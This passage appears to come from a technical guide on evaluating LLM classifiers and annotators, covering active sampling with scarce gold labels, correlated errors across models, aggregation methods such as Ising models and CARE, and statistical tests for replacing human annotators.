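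For language models, how well this approach works depends heavily on where the uncertainty scores come from. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes a method by Gligorić and colleagues that uses the confidence a model states in words. Cook and Song's comparison showed that stated confidence predicts errors only weakly, so it is safer to learn the errors from data. The method in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) starts with a random batch of human labels, then trains a model to predict where the language model's errors are largest and collects more labels there. With only 50 labels in total, the random batch would use up much of the budget and still contain only a few errors to learn from.

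Some random sampling has to continue even after the first batch. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved this for the related problem of ranking chatbots with an imperfect judge. Their method cut costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments, partly by using fewer random comparisons.

If an evaluator checks the interval after every label and stops when it looks good, the interval will miss the true accuracy too often. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid no matter when labelling stops. The simpler solution is to fix the number of labels in advance.

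### When one document in a thousand is positive

Choosing which examples to label matters most when a class is rare. If a pool of a million messages contains 1,000 threats, a prevalence of 0.1%, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is useless here. A less extreme example is the set of classifiers that Shanmugam and colleagues used to predict returns to the emergency department. They were 97.7% accurate, but their AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.60, barely better than chance.

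A random sample of 1,000 messages contains one threat on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains one and the classifier catches it, the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 21% to 100%. Getting 20 threats would take about 20,000 random labels, and the interval would still be about 30 points wide.

Suppose the classifier actually has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It then produces these counts:

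| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,899 alarms are right, a precision of 47%. The random sample can't be used to measure this either, because it contains only about two flagged messages. If it contains one false alarm among 999 harmless messages, the interval for specificity runs from 99.4% to 99.98%. Even with a sensitivity known to be 90%, this narrow interval is consistent with a precision anywhere from 14% to 84%.

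Labelling flagged messages solves this part of the problem with few labels. If an evaluator labels 200 random flagged messages and 95 are real threats, the precision is between 41% and 54%, and the pool contains between about 870 and 1,130 false alarms. Nearly all messages are harmless, so the specificity must be between 99.89% and 99.91%. These 200 labels therefore give far better estimates of both precision and specificity than labels for 1,000 random messages.

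Labels on flagged messages aren't enough to estimate the classifier's sensitivity, because the threats it missed are among the messages it didn't flag. Only about one in 10,000 of those is a threat. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages has a 90% chance of containing none. The Wilson interval would then allow up to about 3,800 missed threats, so the classifier might have caught nearly all the threats or only 19% of them.

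Stratifying by score helps with threats that the classifier narrowly missed. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 missed threats. Labelling 1,000 of them would turn up about eight, which gives a reasonable estimate for that group. The other 988,101 messages contain the remaining 20. If the evaluator labels 500 of these, there is a 99% chance of finding no threats, in which case the estimated sensitivity is about 92%. Finding a single threat would lower the estimate to about 30%, because each label in this group stands for almost 2,000 messages. Active testing has the same weakness, because a threat that the classifier confidently calls harmless gets a low selection probability and a very large weight.

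The alternative is to collect threats from a source that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as user complaints or past investigations. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 such threats, the interval for sensitivity is 83% to 94%. This works only if the collected threats resemble the others in the pool. Complaints probably over-represent blatant threats, which are the easiest for a classifier to catch, so the true sensitivity could be below the interval.

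## Measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes

Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model estimate accuracy wrongly when classifiers share mistakes, and a judge saves fewer gold labels when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. The size of both problems depends on how often language models fail on the same documents, which researchers have measured on tests with known answers.

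### Three measures of shared error

**Agreement when both are wrong** is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the documents they both get wrong. With four options, models that pick wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The measure is useless with two classes, because two wrong models then always agree. It also doesn't measure how often the models fail on the same documents.

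**Error correlation.** Give each document a 1 if the model is wrong and a 0 if it is right, and correlate these numbers between two models. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share of documents equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of documents are both wrong on 4% if their errors are independent, and on 10.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

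**Effective number of votes.** For k models with an average correlation of ρ, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent votes is the number of models divided by the same design effect that applies to several documents by one author. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five such models give 1.95, and the total cannot exceed 1/0.391, or 2.56, however many models are added.

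The formula describes how noisy the average vote is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three two-class classifiers are each wrong on 20% of documents, and any two are both wrong on 10%. The correlation between two classifiers' mistakes is 0.375, and the effective number of votes is 1.7. If the shared mistakes all fall on the same documents, all three classifiers are wrong on 10% of documents and the majority is right on the other 90%. If each pair shares mistakes on different documents, all three are never wrong at once, but two of them are wrong on 30% of documents, so the majority is right on only 70%.

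Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that correlations between pairs of models can also poorly predict how often a whole group fails together. In one comparison, all 67 language models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

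In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance. On Helm, two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Including both in a panel would in effect count one model twice.

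Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. On Helm, a shared developer added 2 percentage points to this agreement, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

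In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For average models from different developers, the differences between the models' ratings and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any error in a human rating affects the differences for every model.

Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because models that give the right answer are all marked wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. All of them missed the same 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but for six of those questions the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

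An evaluator should recheck a gold label that nearly every model contradicts. But rechecking only those labels raises the measured accuracy, because it leaves uncorrected the gold labels that are wrong in the same way as the models. A fair check would also include a random sample of the labels that the models agree with.

More recent models also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share that chose the most common wrong option, agreement between pairs would be somewhat lower. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone don't show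 which model was right.

The vote still did much better than the average model, which was right on 74.6% of questions. The five questions that every model missed were mostly unusual. One required a document that the models had not received, two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

### Nine models worth two votes

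*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides the most detailed measurements for classification. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. SNLI, like MultiNLI, asks how two sentences are related, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story. In every dataset except RewardBench, each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common one served as the gold label. The samples from these three datasets each contained equal shares of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

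| | MultiNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
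| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MultiNLI, the average model was right 67.5% of the time. Majority voting added 4.5 points, but it would have added more than 26 if the models' errors had been independent. Neither Dawid–Skene nor weights calculated from gold labels closed much of that gap. On the other three datasets, the best single model beat every method in the table. Using the gold labels to pick that model slightly inflates its accuracy, but not by enough to explain its 6.5-point lead over the majority vote on SNLI.

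Hard items don't fully explain the correlation. On the 179 MultiNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Within each true class, the correlation was still about 0.34 to 0.48, although Dawid–Skene assumes it is zero. By the same formula, ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets with human labels.

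Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or making the answers more random barely changed the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%.

### When every model is wrong

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MultiNLI items. On 29 of these they gave the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels.

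Many of these items are ambiguous. Thirty-six of the 51 come from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the label that the panel wrongly preferred. But the models also shared a bias. On 26 of the 51, they mistook another relation for a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions.

Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors were independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports higher error rates on medical questions. On three benchmarks, eight candidate answers all agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

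Telling the models to argue the opposite case changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing them retrieved evidence against their answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong verdicts and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is also a weak signal of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question on difficult science and mathematics tests. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was more confident than weaker models but no more accurate.

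### More votes and more developers

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times. Each jury chose the better of two responses in LLMBar, a deliberately tricky test. The error correlation between repeated answers was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These accuracies are weak evidence about correlation, because a model that is right less than half the time would not gain from independent votes either.

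The better evidence is how closely the correlation predicted the accuracy of all the juries. Yang and colleagues modeled right answers with a beta-binomial distribution, as Zhang and Martinez did for "yes" answers. Its beta distribution has the parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the language model's accuracy, s is 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation. These predictions were typically off by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 8 to 9 points for predictions that assumed independence. For a language model that is right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts that a majority of five votes will be right 80.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% if the votes were independent.

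Using models from different developers reduces shared mistakes only modestly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44 on MultiNLI, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Manrique and colleagues also found that models resembled models of similar ability more than models from the same company.

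Even a clear drop in correlation may not reduce shared mistakes much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models from five families on whether claims were true. They read each model's verdict by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation was also lower across families, but shared mistakes were slightly more common.

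A slightly more accurate model can be a better addition to a panel than one whose errors are less correlated with those of the other models. If two classifiers are each wrong on 20% of documents and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula for joint errors gives 9.8% as the share of documents that both get wrong. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

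Choosing models by measured diversity instead of by developer makes their majority votes slightly more accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups had fewer wrong majority votes on all ten benchmarks, but most differences were small, such as 9.0 instead of 9.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro.

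### What shared mistakes do to an evaluation

Scoring classifiers by how often they agree with each other overstates the accuracy of those that make the same mistakes and understates the accuracy of a better one that disagrees with them. In the voting study on SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 84.2% of items and the majority vote on 77.7%, so Claude must have been right and the majority wrong on at least 6.5% of items. An evaluator who took the majority vote as the truth would count all of these as Claude's mistakes. In the voting study on the Colombian law test, the same method would mark at least 19 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers as wrong.

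Using a single model as a judge causes the same problem. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge, replacing the Helm answer key with that model's answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and to underrate more accurate ones.

The bias also extends to models from other developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled the judges' own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy.

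Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found similar problems with newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 sorted 100 students' responses from mathematics tutoring into six categories, such as a conceptual gap or a slip in calculation. Cohen's κ was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the final human labels. Judging the models only by their agreement with each other would have made them seem much more reliable than they were.

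All three models received the same detailed instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have increased their agreement. The human labels were also difficult to settle, since the two raters' initial κ was only 0.59. But a later Gemini model with maximum reasoning came no closer to the human labels (κ = 0.59).

### Methods that model the dependence

Some methods try to allow for shared mistakes instead of assuming there are none. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their Ising models, which include a coupling for every pair of judges, on three two-class tasks. Six language models judged whether a passage answered a question, a comment was toxic, or a summary was factually correct. The methods learned from 1,000 to 3,000 documents per task without gold labels. The table shows how often the combined label was right.

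| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings in both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings for each class | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The best Ising model made 44% fewer errors than the weighted vote on relevance, 25% fewer on toxicity and 18% fewer on summaries. This suggests that the dependence between judges contains information that simple votes don't use. But the main results don't include the best single judge, which beat the vote in several of the other studies.

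CARE, which Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CARE*, looks for hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One factor should be the true quality or class, and another might be a preference for long answers. The method works in four steps:

1. Measure how the scores of each pair of judges are related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split this pattern into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors.
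3. Decide which factor represents the truth.
4. Combine the scores according to how strongly each judge reflects that factor.

CARE-SVD uses only the relations between pairs of judges. CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three nearly independent groups and also uses three-way relations, as Jaffe and colleagues' method does for three classifiers. Zhao and colleagues tested both with 11 to 20 small models. Civil Comments is a toxicity dataset, and the other tasks involve choosing between two texts.

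| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six datasets, by 8 points on average. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three of them, and Dawid–Skene did much worse on the two PKU datasets. Zhao and colleagues report that CARE was the most accurate method on five datasets, but they count whichever version did better on each one. A project would need gold labels to know which version to use.

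Giving less weight to correlated judges can raise or lower the accuracy of their combined vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weights calculated from the error correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Calculating these weights also required gold labels.

More accurate combined labels should be better substitutes for true labels, but neither the Ising study nor the CARE study tested how well such labels estimate the accuracy of individual classifiers. The best toxicity labels in the Ising study were wrong on 21% of comments, so a classifier scored against them could appear up to 21 points more or less accurate than it is. SSME, which also models the dependence between classifiers, estimates accuracy directly. With 20 gold labels, its estimates were off by 2 to 4 points on the two tests with language-model classifiers.

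### What still requires gold labels

Calculating error correlation requires knowing which answers are wrong. In subsamples of the MultiNLI items, the effective number of votes stabilized with about 200 to 300 gold labels. Fifty labels are enough to identify nearly identical classifiers, but not to measure moderate correlations precisely.

CARE also needs outside information to identify which of its hidden factors is the true quality. By default, CARE-SVD assumes it is the factor with the strongest effect across all the judges. If the judges' strongest common tendency is to prefer long answers, CARE-SVD will choose the wrong factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is doubtful. Balasubramanian and colleagues also recommend using a small labelled set to decide how complex the model of dependence should be.

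Contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes without gold labels. Suppose an evaluator asks two models whether a film review is positive and, separately, whether it is negative. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested this check on four datasets, including one of film reviews. On three, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were typically false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. On the fourth, a set of simple statements, less than 3% were false.

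The check misses cases where both models label a negative review as positive and also output that it is not negative. Their answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues proved that an evaluator cannot determine how often this happens from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions about which claims are true.

Gold labels on a random sample avoid the problem, because they measure each classifier's mistakes whether or not other models share them. An evaluator can still use a majority vote or CARE's combined labels as the proxy in PPI++, which stays unbiased even when models share mistakes.

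## Comparisons of LLM annotators with human annotators

The methods described so far treat a gold label as the truth, but it is usually one person's opinion or the majority opinion of a few people, and people often disagree. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (Karjus, 2026) describes a human consensus label as an aggregate of judgments, not direct access to the truth. Some disagreements are mistakes, while others arise because the question has two reasonable answers. For example, a book review can praise a novel's style and attack its politics, so two careful readers may disagree about whether it is positive. Asking about style and politics separately would help more than adding a third reader's vote.

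### Scoring a model against people who disagree

The simplest comparison measures how often a model matches the majority label of a human panel. Suppose three people sort comments into toxic and harmless, and each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority label is then right 94% of the time, so a perfect classifier would match it on 94% of comments. A model as accurate as each person would match it on 81%.

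Each of the three people matches the majority on 87% of comments, because their own vote helps decide the majority. An evaluator who compared the model's 81% with the people's 87% would wrongly conclude that the model is worse. A fair comparison has to leave each person's own vote out of the label used to score them.

The highest achievable accuracy against a majority label depends on the task. A score of 80% could be excellent for judging irony but poor for sorting news by subject. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue that this accuracy therefore can't show whether a model is good enough to replace a person.

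### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor guide when one class is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance agreement is the product of the shares of documents that the two annotators put in a class, summed over all classes. A κ of 0 means that the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each flag 30 of 1,000 comments as toxic:

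| | Person: toxic | Person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: toxic | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Model: harmless | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A person and a model each label the same 1,000 comments, and each marks 30 as toxic. They agree on 950 comments, or 95%. But chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%, so κ is only 0.14. The model finds 5 of the 30 comments that the person considered toxic.

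In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label a medical chatbot's answers. Llama and OLMo agreed 97.6% of the time on whether an answer recommended lab tests or a specialist, but their κ was 0.000 because almost all their labels were "false". OLMo and Qwen agreed only 79% of the time on whether an answer recommended managing symptoms at home, but their κ was 0.48.

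A weakness of kappa is that it changes with the share of each class even when the annotators' error rates stay the same. The toxicity classifier in the first confusion table, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, has a κ of 0.69 against the gold labels when 20% of comments are toxic. If only 5% were toxic, its κ would be 0.41. Under a rule such as "accept any model with a κ above 0.6", the same classifier could therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another, so it is better to report sensitivity and specificity alongside κ.

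Krippendorff's α applies the same idea to any number of annotators, and it allows for missing labels and ordered scales.

### From ChatGPT to a test of replacement

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. It compares ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, in tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its stance on an issue. ChatGPT, given no examples, was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Its labels cost less than $0.003 each, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd workers' labels.

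The language model labeled more accurately than crowd workers, but that result depends on which annotators it was compared with and doesn't show that a model could replace an expert. Its labels were also more consistent than those of crowd workers or trained annotators, though a language model's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the question of replacement into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who label the same random sample, typically of 50 to 100 documents. The test has six steps:

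1. Leave out one person.
2. For each document, compute the share of the remaining people who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats this person if its figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
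5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 documents the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12, the left-out person does so on 15, and they tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the model scores 85% and the person 88%, and the difference has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the person is an expert, the model's score only has to be significantly above 68%, and it clearly is. If the person is a crowd worker, it has to be significantly above 78%, and the evidence is too weak (p = 0.09). The model can therefore pass or fail on the same labels depending on ε, so a report that it passed should include the value of ε.

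Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the five tasks with fixed classes, using prompts without examples.

| Task | Two people agree | GPT-4o matches the majority | People it beat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words, 16 classes | 33% | 38% | 50% | Pass |
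| Quality of emotional support | 69% | 63% | 75% | Pass |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 66% | 68% | 0% | Fail |
| Framing of climate news | 79% | 80% | 100% | Pass |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 90% | Pass |

GPT-4o passed the test on word relations with an accuracy of 38% but failed it on chatbot conversations with an accuracy of 68%. The failure may partly reflect a small sample. On average, GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out person on 77% of documents, both for conversations and for emotional support. But each person had labelled about 82 items for conversations and about 640 for emotional support, so a real advantage was much easier to detect for emotional support. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the model is worse than the people.

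A model can also pass overall but fail on parts of a task. When the researchers tested each feature of a set of skin-lesion images separately, all the models they tried passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

### How current models do

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every document, which crowdsourcing projects rarely arrange. In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, who include the designers of the original test, published a version without this requirement. It repeatedly samples documents at random with replacement, picks three human labels for each document, and computes Krippendorff's α. For each sample, it then replaces one of each document's three labels with the model's and computes α again. The model passes if this replacement increases disagreement, 1 − α, by at most 10% in more than 95% of the samples. For example, if α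 is 0.60 with only human labels, it may fall no lower than 0.56 with the model's labels included.

They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model on every dataset. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, or 47%, but the extra passes are less reliable because they chose and tested the prompt on the same documents.

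The average includes 11 small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets when its prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 datasets with at least one prompt, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a far smaller open model.

The task mattered at least as much as the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness data (α = 0.90), and replacing one of them with the best model for that dataset cut α to 0.61.

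Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass when α, which measures agreement among people, fell below 0.1. On at least five of the datasets, α was 0.12 or lower. The researchers recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2.

One image dataset had true labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked against them. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. However, no comparison based on human labels can reveal a bias that people and the model share.

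Both tests also consider replacing one member of a panel, where two people can still outvote a model that misreads sarcasm. There is no such safeguard when the model labels the whole pool alone. Both tests need far more labels than a small project has. About 100 documents are often enough for the newer test, but with three human labels each, that is 300 labels.

### When model labels change a study's conclusion

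Social scientists usually want labels to answer another question, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even accurate labels can give the wrong answer if the errors differ between the groups. Suppose 10% of posts are toxic in each of two forums, and a classifier labels 95% of posts correctly in both. If all its errors are false alarms in the first forum and missed toxic posts in the second, it would label 15% of posts as toxic in the first and 5% in the second. With 1,000 posts from each forum, this false difference would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

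*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often labels from LLMs lead to wrong conclusions. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then with labels from 18 models, using several prompts, and counted how often the model labels changed whether the result was statistically significant.

Annotations from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and those from the smallest models did so for about half. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology or the framing of an issue, for some models and prompts. The annotations more often hid a real effect than produced a false one. Even when they correctly showed a significant effect, its estimated size was often wrong.

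The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the original result was to the threshold of significance. For p-values near 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. Some of these changes would probably also occur if a second team of people relabelled the texts, since a tiny change can push a p-value of 0.049 above 0.05. The 31% is therefore not entirely due to the models.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. But by choosing the model and the wording, a researcher could get a wrong result for most hypotheses. At least one of the combinations tested produced a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Among hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68%.

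Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found similar instability in labels for business research, where changing the wording, context or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Committing to a model and prompt in advance stops a researcher from picking the most interesting result, but it doesn't remove the bias of that combination.

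Tests using just 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections similar in purpose to PPI reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

A test with 100 labels has little power, so it rarely finds any effect, real or false. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong. Human labels are therefore much better for avoiding false discoveries than for finding small effects.

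### Classes and conventions that prompts miss

A model can have a good overall score and still almost never get one class right. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on classifying 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT is a small model trained on texts about conflict and then fine-tuned on attacks from before 2017. The table shows overall accuracy and the F1 for five of the nine types.

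| | ConfliBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.7% | 65.9% | 61.0% | 56.5% |

Words such as "explosion" or "detonated" make bombings easy to recognise without training. "Unknown" is a leftover category, and its meaning depends on how vague a description had to be before the database's coders used it. The prompt's instruction to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions didn't specify that threshold. Meher calls the prompted models zero-shot, but the prompt in the appendix includes five worked examples, none of them labelled "Unknown". Including one or two with that label might have helped.

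About a tenth of the attack labels in the full test set are "Unknown", so a random sample of 100 events would contain around ten or eleven of them. That is too few to measure sensitivity precisely but enough to reveal a failure like this one. If a model recognised none of 11 such events, the Wilson interval would put its sensitivity for the class below 26%. Printing the full confusion table takes no extra effort and would show the problem, which an evaluator who reports only overall accuracy would miss.

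Unstated rules of this kind were also the most common reason that Jev, the model built only for classification, scored lower than classifiers from published papers. This happened on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each.

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
| The annotators followed a convention that the class name doesn't express | 18 |
| Very many classes | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
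| Other or unclear | 11 |

In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and assigned it to 85 posts, although it was the gold label for 150. The problem wasn't specific to Jev, since competing models also fell short on the convention test sets they were run on.

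The counts are approximate, because a language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, with a κ of 0.67 between the two. The researchers also tested the explanation by stating the conventions in the prompts. This raised scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for fully optimised sets of questions. Unstated conventions are therefore one cause of the gap, but stating them didn't close most of it.

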